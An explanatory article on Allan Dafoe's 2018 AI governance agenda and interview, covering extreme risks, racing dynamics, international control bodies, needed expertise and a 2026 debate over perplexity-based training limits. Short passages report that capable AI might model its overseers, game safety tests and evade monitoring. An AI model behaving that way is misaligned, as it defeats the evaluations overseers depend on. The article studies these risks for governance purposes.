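# Allan Dafoe's 2018 account of what AI governance needed and how to work in it

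## Who was Allan Dafoe in 2018, and what state was the field in?

AI governance is the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced artificial intelligence, including the norms, policies and institutions this requires. In 2018 the field was small and very new, and many newcomers first learned about it from two texts by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied global catastrophic risks and closed in 2024.

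### The two texts and their dates

One text is a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, by Wiblin and Harris (2018). Robert Wiblin interviewed Dafoe, and Keiran Harris produced the episode. Their employer, 80,000 Hours, released it on 18 May 2018 as episode 31 of its podcast. The organization advises people on using their careers to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and much of the second half of the interview is career advice.

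Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) is a report of about fifty pages. The title page dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. Dafoe addressed it to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, such as those in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. This readership partly explains why the agenda concentrates on extreme risks, though Dafoe added that he did not necessarily mean to call them probable. He also warned that the text was long and dense, that it strayed beyond his expertise, and that getting up to speed in the field could take several months. He was the main author, but colleagues contributed substantially to some portions, and the acknowledgements list nearly forty names.

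The two publication dates are three months apart, but Wiblin almost certainly recorded the interview in early November 2017, about six months before its release. Dafoe mentions that he has just come from lunch after his talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* page (2017) gives the conference dates as 3–5 November 2017, and Dafoe's own list of talks includes one there on "AI Governance". He also says that he is just back from a meeting in Berlin of the Partnership on AI, a body that brings technology companies together with universities and nonprofits. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Center Joins Partnership on AI* places that meeting in the week of 23 October. Dafoe also refers in passing to "2017 AI". Someone seems to have updated the introduction between the recording and the release. The transcript gives Dafoe's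 Oxford title, Senior Research Fellow, in square brackets, but in January the announcement of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), still listed him as an assistant professor at Yale.

The advice therefore dates from the autumn of 2017. When Dafoe told listeners that the field had no single canonical paper, the agenda was still a draft. He had presented a version of it to Oxford's international relations colloquium days earlier, on 26 October, under the title *The Global Politics of the AI Revolution* (University of Oxford, 2017). He based his view of what AI could do on systems that played Go and Atari games. His remarks on how to get into the field also predate the largest grant and the new training schemes of 2018. The agenda is the better guide to his settled views in 2018, though it too began in 2017.

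### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

Dafoe had been interested in AI since he was a student, when he followed the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue and read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A graph in that book projects the growth of computing power far into the future and marks where it would match the brain of an animal, of one human and of all humans. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the comparison with brains was "hugely problematic". The trend still convinced him that very powerful computers would arrive within a hundred years, though he was not convinced by Kurzweil's utopian forecast of how society would respond.

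He looked for a discipline in which to study this. Cornell's doctoral programme in science and technology studies sounded broad enough, but the department leaned towards social constructivism, which explains technology by the choices and interests of the people who make it. Dafoe wanted to explain large patterns, such as the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Speaking to 80,000 Hours again in 2025, he recalled his surprise when the department told him that this was technological determinism and that no serious person defended it. He wrote his master's thesis on technological determinism.

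One of the thesis's cases was Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers tried to isolate the country until Commodore Perry arrived from the United States seeking trade. Dafoe concluded that a group can build the society it wants only within limits set by military and economic competition. The idea returns in the agenda, where one of four sources of catastrophic risk is competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value in order to keep up.

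After Cornell he moved into political science. He first meant to study AI's effects on labour, but became "distracted", as he put it, by great-power politics and war. He wrote his 2012 dissertation at Berkeley on reputation and war. Later, while teaching at Yale, he published articles on the peace among democracies, honour as a motive for fighting, and statistical methods for establishing causes.

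In his 2017 talk at EA Global Boston, Dafoe applied a lesson from his work on war to AI. He pointed out that most wars are small but that the two world wars account for most battle deaths. Extrapolating from this pattern puts most of the expected harm in wars that kill a billion people or more. No such war has happened, and he told the audience not to take his figures too seriously. He wanted them to keep in mind that a small probability of an enormous loss is not zero, and that researchers who study only the common cases will miss the ones that matter most.

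Until 2016, though, AI was something he talked about at social events. He often ended these conversations by assuring friends that there was still time, because machines could not beat people at Go. The game should favour a machine, since it has two players, clear rules and no hidden information, and is zero-sum. A computer that failed at Go would not soon outdo people at poetry or investment, let alone at leading countries. Then AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, who had predicted that he would win by a near-landslide.

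Dafoe had long told himself that he would start on AI once he had tenure, a permanent post that would give him the freedom to change subject. By his own standard he could no longer wait, and he contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at FHI, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI. He also drew a lesson about forecasting from the Go result. He thought it surprised the world less because of a technical breakthrough than because DeepMind had put talent and resources into Go without outsiders realising, and that the same could happen with a more consequential task.

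In December 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), released a working paper on policy for machine superintelligence, which appears in the *FHI Annual Review 2016*. In July 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project gave Yale $299,320 for Dafoe's research. The money covered two full-time research assistants and a year spent partly in Oxford, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017). In its review of the last quarter of 2017, FHI (2018) announced a Governance of AI Program with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The program became GovAI.

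### What the terms meant

AI governance and AI safety share the goal of AI that benefits humanity, but Dafoe's agenda separates them by subject. AI safety deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, and governance with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Governance tries to raise the odds that these people have the "goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" to act for humanity's benefit.

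Time is on that list because of a conjecture that Dafoe put forward in Boston and thought plausible. The conjecture is that making an AI system pursue what its builders intend may be fairly easy if they can test the finished system at length, as drug companies test a medicine, and almost impossible if they cannot. Whether they have the time depends on competitors, investors and governments. A laboratory that fears losing a race may skip tests that its own safety researchers know how to run, and technical advances alone would not fix that.

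Dafoe used "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018, whether or not they have general intelligence. He defined transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He intended this as a middle course between writers who reserved "transformative" for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution and writers who applied it to the routine reorganisation of an industry. He conceded that a wider definition might draw attention away from the largest impacts, but argued that huge changes can start small, and that few people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would have thought them revolutionary.

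The field's terms were not yet settled. People in the field had mostly called it "AI strategy", and Dafoe used both that name and "AI governance" in the interview. In the interview and at Stanford in January 2018, he also used "AI governance" for one of the field's three clusters of questions. That cluster became "AI ideal governance" in the agenda, so readers comparing the texts have to check whether "AI governance" means the whole field or the one cluster.

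### A field of a few people

Dafoe told Wiblin that "almost a dozen" people in his group were working on aspects of the governance problem. In its annual report for 2018, after a year of what Dafoe called substantial growth, GovAI counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich, who were often in residence. Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung shared one and a half posts as project managers. Dafoe's figure probably includes affiliates and part-time staff, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean the group had shrunk.

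Those few people and their associates produced more than ten pieces of research in 2018, including Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy and a report on malicious uses of AI that more than fifty news outlets covered. Dafoe wanted more research, and complained in the interview that speaking engagements and community-building left too little time for it and that colleagues had many ideas nobody had yet written up.

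GovAI, the field's new centre, listed three sources of money but relied heavily on one of them, the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy's award of up to £13.3 million was by far the largest, but it went to FHI as a whole. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) explains that £6 million was committed up front, with further funds for recruiting staff. Good Ventures described the award as covering biosecurity and other research as well as AI over three years. The grants closer to GovAI's own work were much smaller. Open Philanthropy separately gave Oxford £323,646 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave $276,000, and the political scientist Baobao Zhang worked with GovAI on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial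 Intelligence Fund.

At a conference at Asilomar in California in early 2017, several people said that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier. Dafoe agreed and repeated the remark, which later readers often attribute to him. The comparison was with a meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015, when only a handful of people in the world worked seriously and full time on AI safety. Dafoe repeated a story about a doctoral student and supervisor who met there and hadn't known that the other cared about the subject. By 2017 the leading AI companies had safety teams. He thought governance lagged because AI researchers had been the first to see the problem, while social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology. He expected a much more substantial research community within two years.

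AI governance was slightly less established than the comparison suggests. AI safety had a home discipline in computer science, with a large annual conference and a standard introductory paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, while governance had no equivalent conference or paper. Political scientists who heard Dafoe speak took the subject seriously, but a questioner at Yale asked how he would be empirical about the future, and he admitted that political science did not entirely support such work. People were interested in the field, but Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post now labeled "No longer endorsed", said it was short of well-defined questions and of institutions able to absorb new researchers.

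### Why the work could not wait for superintelligence

Much of the concern about AI in these circles centred on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks. Wiblin asked what Dafoe would say to people who thought it was far off. Dafoe first answered that a prudent society should spread its policy effort over many risks, including any it cannot confidently rule out. He also thought superintelligence might not be far off. In a survey of AI researchers that he had helped to run, the typical respondent gave machines about a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task within ten years. He cautioned that people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it.

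His second answer didn't rely on any forecast. He said that even if scientific progress in AI had stopped in 2017, and people only collected more data, built more sensors and added computing capacity, he could still see four extreme risks.

- **Work and inequality.** Industry's use of existing AI could displace labour on a mass scale and sharply widen inequality.
- **Oligopoly.** An AI service costs little to extend to one more customer, and each customer supplies data that improves the service and attracts others. A few companies could become almost impossible to dislodge. Governments might then stop trusting free trade and build up national champions, as they once did in oil, cars and aircraft. He saw China as doing so already.
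- **Surveillance and repression.** Cameras and algorithms could identify people by face or gait, profile likely opponents of a government and tailor persuasion to each of them. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on citizens, and autonomous weapons would not refuse.
- **Nuclear stability.** States deter a nuclear attack by keeping some missiles hidden, on submarines and mobile launchers, so that they can strike back. Better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors could expose most of them. Hypersonic missiles would meanwhile shorten the time in which leaders must decide whether to retaliate.

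The written introduction to the episode has five risks, because it separates surveillance from autonomous weapons.

Dafoe offered these as plausible outcomes and put no probabilities on them. The thought experiment is also loose, because it holds AI methods fixed but lets everything around them develop, and the nuclear case depends on missiles and sensors as much as on AI. It still shows that the argument for governance research did not rest on superintelligence alone. Even someone who doubted superintelligence would have to explain why cheap mass surveillance or submarines that can be tracked were not a concern.

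He stated the point most strongly in the interview. For the Stanford lecture two months later, he attributed a similar list to "existing and soon-to-exist" capabilities. In the agenda, he tied the catastrophic risks to advanced AI. Two of those risks, entrenched totalitarianism and great-power war, are larger versions of dangers he had described to Wiblin. The agenda adds that broadly superhuman systems might not share human values, which could lead to human extinction.

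## Which questions did the research agenda set out?

Dafoe began the agenda with a scenario in which, a year from then, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion, strategy or AI research itself. Nobody knows which abilities would come first, how to build such a system safely, or how to deploy it so that the whole world benefits. Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

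Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe were entrenched totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and competition that slowly forces everyone to give up what they care about. He thought developers were much more likely to build systems with the wrong values if they were racing each other, because safety work takes time. He treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, including people in other countries and later generations. He thought the right institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them.

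Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to building a city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. AI politics is like the rivalry among developers, residents and businesses, who may harm one another unless they find ways to cooperate. AI ideal governance is like the master plan, which describes the best city they could build together.

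### The technical landscape

The first question Dafoe asked in this cluster was whether AI could improve suddenly across many tasks at once. If so, research on the order in which dangerous abilities will arrive would be largely wasted, because most would arrive together. One route to a sudden jump is removing a bottleneck. Suppose progress depends on three inputs, such as computing power, data and ideas, and the scarcest sets the pace, so that progress equals min(X, Y, Z). If X = 0 and Y = Z = 1, progress is 0, and a single breakthrough that raises X to 1 also raises progress to 1. Dafoe called an idle stock of a needed input an "overhang". Other routes include AI that speeds up AI research. He cited arguments on both sides and noted that technology had usually advanced gradually and unevenly.

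Another question is how the safety of a system depends on what developers put into making it safe, a relation he called the safety production function. The inputs include money, computing power, talent, time for evaluation, limits on what the system can do once deployed, and a workplace in which people report risks. Opinions about the cost varied widely. The optimistic view is that developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1–10% of what the system costs to develop. A middle view is that it takes 10–100%. The pessimistic view is that safety costs more than the system itself and is like a Moon landing without a single test launch.

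Competition makes the performance lost to safety a political matter. If a safe system performs 2% worse than an unsafe one, a company can accept that loss as long as its customers barely notice. If safety takes away 30% of performance, and the best system wins most of the profit or military advantage, a careful company loses to a careless one. Dafoe concluded that governance would be much harder, and might call for "more extreme solutions", if the trade-off between safety and performance were steep and being slightly ahead brought large rewards. If the trade-off were gentle, the world could probably manage without radical new institutions.

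### AI politics

The second cluster covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. On domestic politics, Dafoe asked what might suddenly rouse public opinion. He gave the precedent of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. American intelligence already knew of Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not significant, but within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy.

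He introduced international security as potentially the most important part of the cluster, and devoted much of it to races. He defined a technology race as one in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains, so each competitor is tempted to give up safety, transparency or accountability for speed. He thought it plausible that races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. A laboratory with a lead of two years rather than two months can spend a year on tests and still be ahead. But he asked whether this conclusion was robust, and cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. If narrow margins do increase the danger, AI leaders have a reason to keep their methods from spreading, which would break with the open publication that was normal in AI research in 2018.

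Dafoe considered four models of international body that might avoid or end an AI race. The weakest is an agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. He judged this almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A body modelled on the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also check compliance, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. A stronger one could enforce the rules itself. The strongest, an Atomic Development Authority, takes its name from American proposals of 1946 for an international agency to control dangerous nuclear materials. The AI version would be outside any great power's control and would have a monopoly on developing militarily important AI.

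Each step up requires powerful states to give up more, and makes it more important that nobody can capture the agency. Dafoe wanted researchers to study the failure of the 1946 proposals, but cautioned that its lessons may not apply well to AI because AI involves different nations, private companies and broader stakes.

### AI ideal governance

Dafoe called the third cluster the least developed, both in his text and among people working on AI governance. Its central question is what the world would build if it could cooperate well enough. Answering it requires some idea of which values people share, and he saw a conflict between two overarching principles, security and autonomy. Security might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. Either would conflict with autonomy, which includes freedom and national sovereignty.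 He therefore asked which arrangement would stabilise the world with the least intrusion.

Dafoe also asked which questions institutions could settle early. Nobody in 2018 knew who would own the wealth that advanced AI might create. People care less about distant gains than about present ones, and an extra dollar matters less to the very rich. For these reasons, he thought countries or companies might agree to share a future fortune while it was still hypothetical, though they would resist once they had it. A good long-term plan could also make cooperation easier in the meantime by reassuring powerful governments and companies that the final arrangement would suit them.

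### How to choose among the questions

Dafoe deliberately listed the agenda's questions without ranking them. He told readers not to expect strong advice about which work to put first. He said he could advise a particular person, but that the community had a vast range of work to do and its members should specialise.

Dafoe advised researchers to favour questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and for which they have a comparative advantage and a real interest. A question is more likely to be important if it bears directly on an urgent decision or could change how the whole problem is understood. It is more tractable if the researcher can describe a well-defined strategy for answering it, study it in isolation, or reduce it to a matter of fact. It is more likely to be neglected if the answer brings no one profit or power and falls outside the usual academic fields. But he also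 suggested that the simplest approach was for researchers to begin with whatever catches their interest and "start furiously working".

There is a good case for leaving the list unranked, because a single ranking could have sent a political theorist and a machine learning engineer to the same problem, and a field this young could easily have ranked the problems wrongly. But this made it harder for newcomers to choose a problem. Dafoe gave no weights for his five criteria, which often conflict. Verifying an arms treaty for AI, for example, is very important but hard to study in isolation. Beginners also cannot easily tell which problems are tractable or neglected. The field had too few researchers to cover its vast range of work, so they had to set some priorities anyway.

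Dafoe's views on which questions mattered most under which conditions are scattered through the text rather than compiled into a ranking. He thought that questions about domestic politics mattered less if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason broadly across domains, was coming within ten years. He also thought that questions about the international economy mattered most until AI gave states a military advantage, after which security would probably dominate. Readers can use these remarks to make a short list of questions that fits their own view of the future.

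Someone who studies biased hiring software or wrongful arrests could also object that the agenda's focus on extreme risks draws scarce researchers towards disasters that may never happen, based on forecasts that Dafoe himself did not regard as especially reliable. In the preface, he answered that extreme risks often need earlier attention than opportunities do, that markets are less likely to deal with them, and that people dislike losses so much that preventing them greatly improves welfare. The point about markets is strong because no company would bear all the damage from a global catastrophe, but the point about losses is weaker because it supports preventing moderate harms just as well. His best reply, later in the agenda, is that many near-term security problems are "lite" versions of the extreme ones and that solutions to them may serve as a foundation. Dafoe later argued in a chapter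 for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* that the field should have a broad scope.

### A worked example: limiting AI by perplexity

Appendix A of the agenda sets out what makes a good forecasting target, meaning a milestone that indicates how close some important event is. Dafoe wanted milestones that AI would almost certainly have reached if the event had happened or nearly happened, and almost certainly would not have reached otherwise. He also wanted milestones that outsiders can observe and that nobody can reach by a trick.

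Even a good alarm can mislead when the event is rare. If both probabilities are 0.9 and E holds in 10 cases out of 100, the alarm sounds correctly in 9 of those 10 and falsely in 9 of the other 90, so only half of its alarms are correct.

In late 2026 the leading laboratories argued over an indicator of this kind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. Laboratories usually report its logarithm, the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural,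 a loss of 0.99 means that the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments of text, and a loss of 0.76 lowers that number to 2.1.

Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, but he did not know what they would be. He proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements.

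This reference, not Dafoe, applies his test to this proposal. Let E mean that a developer has, or nearly has, a model with dangerous new capabilities, and Y that the model's loss has fallen below the limit. Dafoe wrote the test for forecasts, where the worry is that someone reaches a milestone while the event is still far off. Under a limit, developers instead gain from having the capability while the loss stays above the limit, so the number to watch is P(Y|E), the probability of Y given E.

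Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The table also includes two illustrative thresholds, a loss limit of 0.88 and an index score of 140 that represents the dangerous event.

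| Model | Loss | Capability index | Y: loss below 0.88? | E: index of at least 140? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The limit misses both of the more capable models and stops one that is less capable. Among these four models, P(Y|E) is 0 and P(not Y|not E) is one half. They are a few examples that support Kaplan's argument, so they cannot show how often the measure fails in general.

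They also come from an unusual period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training supplied almost all the progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months instead of nearly three years. Loss may now track capability better than it did for the models in the table.

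A binding limit could undo that improvement by sending effort back into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might be the more dangerous path. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same held for the leading laboratories, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the same would hold, especially if developers had no other way to improve their models.

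The proposal also falls short of Dafoe's demand for clear, public milestones, because each laboratory measures loss on its own private code and outsiders cannot compare the levels. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) added that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word. This lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard.

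Deliberate gaming is harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagined a developer building extremely capable models that never use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still favoured a perplexity limit over nothing, and thought it could be part of a better scheme. Davidmanheim considered a perplexity limit harder to game than most alternatives.

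By Dafoe's standard, perplexity is too weak to be the only limit. He had asked for a set of indicators that together cover the different routes to an important event, and Kaplan's alternative resembles such a set. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. If crossing the limit on any one of these is enough to stop a developer, dangerous models are less likely to be missed, but false alarms become more frequent.

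### The list in 2025 and 2026

Dafoe conjectured that countries are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI if they see great danger in failing to agree, trust one another, agree on what compliance means, can verify it easily, would lose little if another party cheated, and have little reason to cheat themselves. He thought AI did poorly on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about a shared sense of danger, and about trust, since China and the West had a "relatively cooperative relationship compared to other international arms races".

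This premise was optimistic even in 2018. Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe described Western fears that China was using its market power to extract technology, and said these fears had arguably motivated President Trump's trade war. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, and nobody planning a treaty in 2026 could assume this premise still held.

The other conditions are still relevant and explain much of the trouble with the laboratories' proposals, though Dafoe had countries in mind. At least some developers now share a sense of danger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they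 did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Their own account shows the incentive to cheat, since OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Dafoe also thought that cheating would matter less if everyone could predict that the next systems would not be transformative, but Pachocki predicts the opposite.

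The weakest of the four international models has attracted the most visible support. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. Kaplan went further on verification and, according to The Rupture Brief, raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the laboratories.

Dafoe's description of the problems has lasted better than his coverage of the remedies. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, still begins with AI's technical characteristics, paths of development and timelines. Dafoe wrote much less about the tools that governments and companies have since come to rely on.

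The agenda's clearest omission is control of computing power. Dafoe listed computing power among the inputs to AI progress and cited a finding that the amount used to train leading systems was doubling every three and a half months. But he mentioned controlling it mainly in a parenthesis, when he asked about closing off research or "assets (like compute)". He did not ask how a government could use its control over chips to slow a rival or detect a secret training run. In the 2026 debate, Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred caps on computing power to any limit on perplexity.

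Dafoe asked few questions about testing, but he warned that safety tests might not be enough, because an intelligent system could model its overseers and game the test. Pachocki now expects models to become even more aware of when people are evaluating them. Dafoe did not ask who should run the tests or which results should stop a release. In 2023, companies began to publish safety frameworks with such thresholds. The closest he came to discussing them was a footnote mentioning that several companies had introduced self-governance measures.

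Dafoe discussed domestic regulation and public opinion together in a short passage, where his main concern was that alarmed voters might push governments into "overly reactive" rules. Lawmakers have since written requirements that depend on technical tools nobody has yet built. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research that governance requires, gives examples from the European Union, the United States and China. Dafoe had asked how far outsiders could observe whether an AI system was safe, but he developed the question mainly for agreements between states.

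## Which backgrounds and kinds of researcher did the field need?

The agenda's questions range from the price of computing power to the constitution of a world AI agency, and no single discipline covers them all. Dafoe expected AI to affect every part of society, and he told Wiblin and Harris that "we basically need a social science of the AI revolution".

### Expertise by cluster

Dafoe named the kinds of expertise that would help in each part of the agenda. In the interview he named fields without sorting them by cluster, so their placement in the right-hand column is approximate.

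| Cluster | Expertise named in the agenda | Fields named in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | AI, economic modelling, statistics, technology forecasting, history of technology, collecting and combining expert judgements, scenario planning, neuroscience and evolution | Forecasting, economics |
| AI politics | Domestic politics, international relations, national security | International relations, diplomatic history, economics, public opinion research |
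| AI ideal governance | Ethics, psychology, global public opinion, culture, religion, political science, political theory, political economy, public choice | Ethics and moral philosophy, institutional and constitutional design, public choice |

Forecasters can replace loose predictions with ones that anyone can score. One sample project in the agenda is a model that estimates how long AI will take to beat people at a task, based on AI's past performance and the trend in inputs such as computing power. If the model fails, Dafoe wrote, researchers at least have "hard evidence of our ignorance". He did not explain what neuroscience and evolution would add. They probably bear on whether general intelligence is one faculty or many, which affects how suddenly AI could improve.

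Economists can build models of a race between developers and work out when it becomes most dangerous. Specialists in international relations can ask which states would form an alliance to protect a lead in AI. Dafoe suggested that public opinion researchers study groups that have already lost jobs or lived under new forms of surveillance, because their reactions may show how larger populations will respond later.

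Public choice applies economics to voting and government. Scholars in this field or in institutional design could work out voting rules for an international AI agency that powerful states would accept and no faction could capture. Dafoe wanted to recruit such people and learn from them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". Moral philosophers could look for principles that protect people from large mistakes while their values are still changing.

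The best-developed example is a case study for a diplomatic historian on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for nuclear control. The historian would first ask what made control look possible. The earlier Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on which the plan drew, identified steps in producing nuclear material that a country would take only if it was considering a bomb, so an agency could concentrate on the sites where those steps took place. The historian would then ask whether AI has an equivalent. Dafoe doubted it, because a system built for one task can often do a dangerous one, and because AI promises far more economic gain than nuclear energy did.

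The historian would then ask why the Baruch Plan failed. Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, and said that the episode "wasn't a clean, natural experiment" on whether binding control can work. One government's refusal is weak evidence about how the next attempt would go, so the historian would need other cases. Dafoe suggested the physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station and joint research on nuclear fusion. These are also imperfect comparisons, because they involved countries cooperating to build something, while the Baruch Plan would have required countries to give something up.

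### Why economists moved first

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that economists were already taking transformative AI seriously. He named Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones, and said economists were modelling its effects on growth, unemployment and the displacement of workers. Political scientists were interested too, but those in some branches of the discipline prefer methods that suit the subject poorly.

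Experimenters compare people or places that received a treatment with others that did not, which they cannot yet do for a technology that does not exist. Statisticians need records of past cases, and there may be none that resemble advanced AI. Researchers also have to consider many possible futures, which makes firm conclusions hard to reach. Economists have an easier time, probably because their profession accepts a formal model of an imaginary economy as a contribution in itself.

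Dafoe argued that the question should determine the method. He compared doing the reverse to searching for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. He had worked on statistical methods himself, and the agenda lists statistical analysis among the approaches to AI politics, along with case studies, formal theory and close contact with decision-makers. Surveys and measurements of current AI systems work well, but researchers run into trouble when they want the same rigour for a claim about 2040.

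### Where "law" comes from

Law is missing from both of Dafoe's lists of the backgrounds the work needed, although he treated it in the agenda as a subject to study. He asked, for example, what legal tools a state could use to take control of AI companies, and he thought customary international law was unlikely to matter much for cooperation between great powers.

Lawyers do appear in Carrick Flynn's post of September 2017, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn listed six kinds of expertise that would be especially helpful:

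- Mandarin, Chinese politics or China's machine learning community
- international relations, including international law and the design of institutions
- experience at a high level in policy, diplomacy or defence
- forecasting, of technology and other things
- quantitative social science, such as economics or the analysis of surveys
- law or policy

Flynn also recommended studying law to people who wanted to put AI policy into practice. He had trained as a lawyer at Yale, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Carrick Flynn* (2022), and later became founding assistant director of GovAI, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

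Miles Brundage made the fuller case for law in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a career guide published by 80,000 Hours. He observed that many people in AI policy had a legal background. Political scientists tend to work at a high level of abstraction, he wrote, while lawyers are useful for the detailed issues that organisations face, such as liability for driverless cars. Lawyers can also identify the tools for influencing how people develop and use AI. Brundage thought the shortage was of specialists in security and intelligence.

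Flynn and Brundage recommended law, but Dafoe did not do so in either 2018 text. It is easy to credit him with the guide's contents because he commented on drafts of both their documents, and Wiblin sent listeners to the guide for places to work and people to study with. When Wiblin mentioned that Dafoe had put suggestions into it, Dafoe answered "Of course". He must have known of the recommendation and may well have agreed with it, but Flynn and Brundage both warned that their reviewers did not necessarily agree with them.

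### Did most people have to wait?

Flynn thought other work was being held back by the need for what he called disentanglement research, a name he described as "squishy" and made up for the post. It means turning tangled ideas, in a field without settled concepts or methods, into questions that other people can answer. His model for this kind of researcher was Nick Bostrom.

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example of asking how AI could plausibly develop and how the right policies would differ in each case. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly from roughly its present level to outperforming people at nearly everything. Once someone has sorted out the possibilities, a researcher can say, for instance, that a policy would help in two of them and fail in a third. Until then, two people arguing about the policy may be picturing different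 futures without realising it.

Flynn compared this ability to an aptitude for mathematics or languages. He thought it was rare and did not necessarily go with other talents. The only good sign of it he knew of was past success. He had tried it himself and failed. He concluded that a large majority of interested people, including extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. Most policy work also had to wait, because laws are hard to reverse and arms races are easier to start than to stop. Meanwhile, people could build their skills, look for influential positions, especially in the US federal government, or take jobs in operations, where FHI alone had four posts to fill within a few months.

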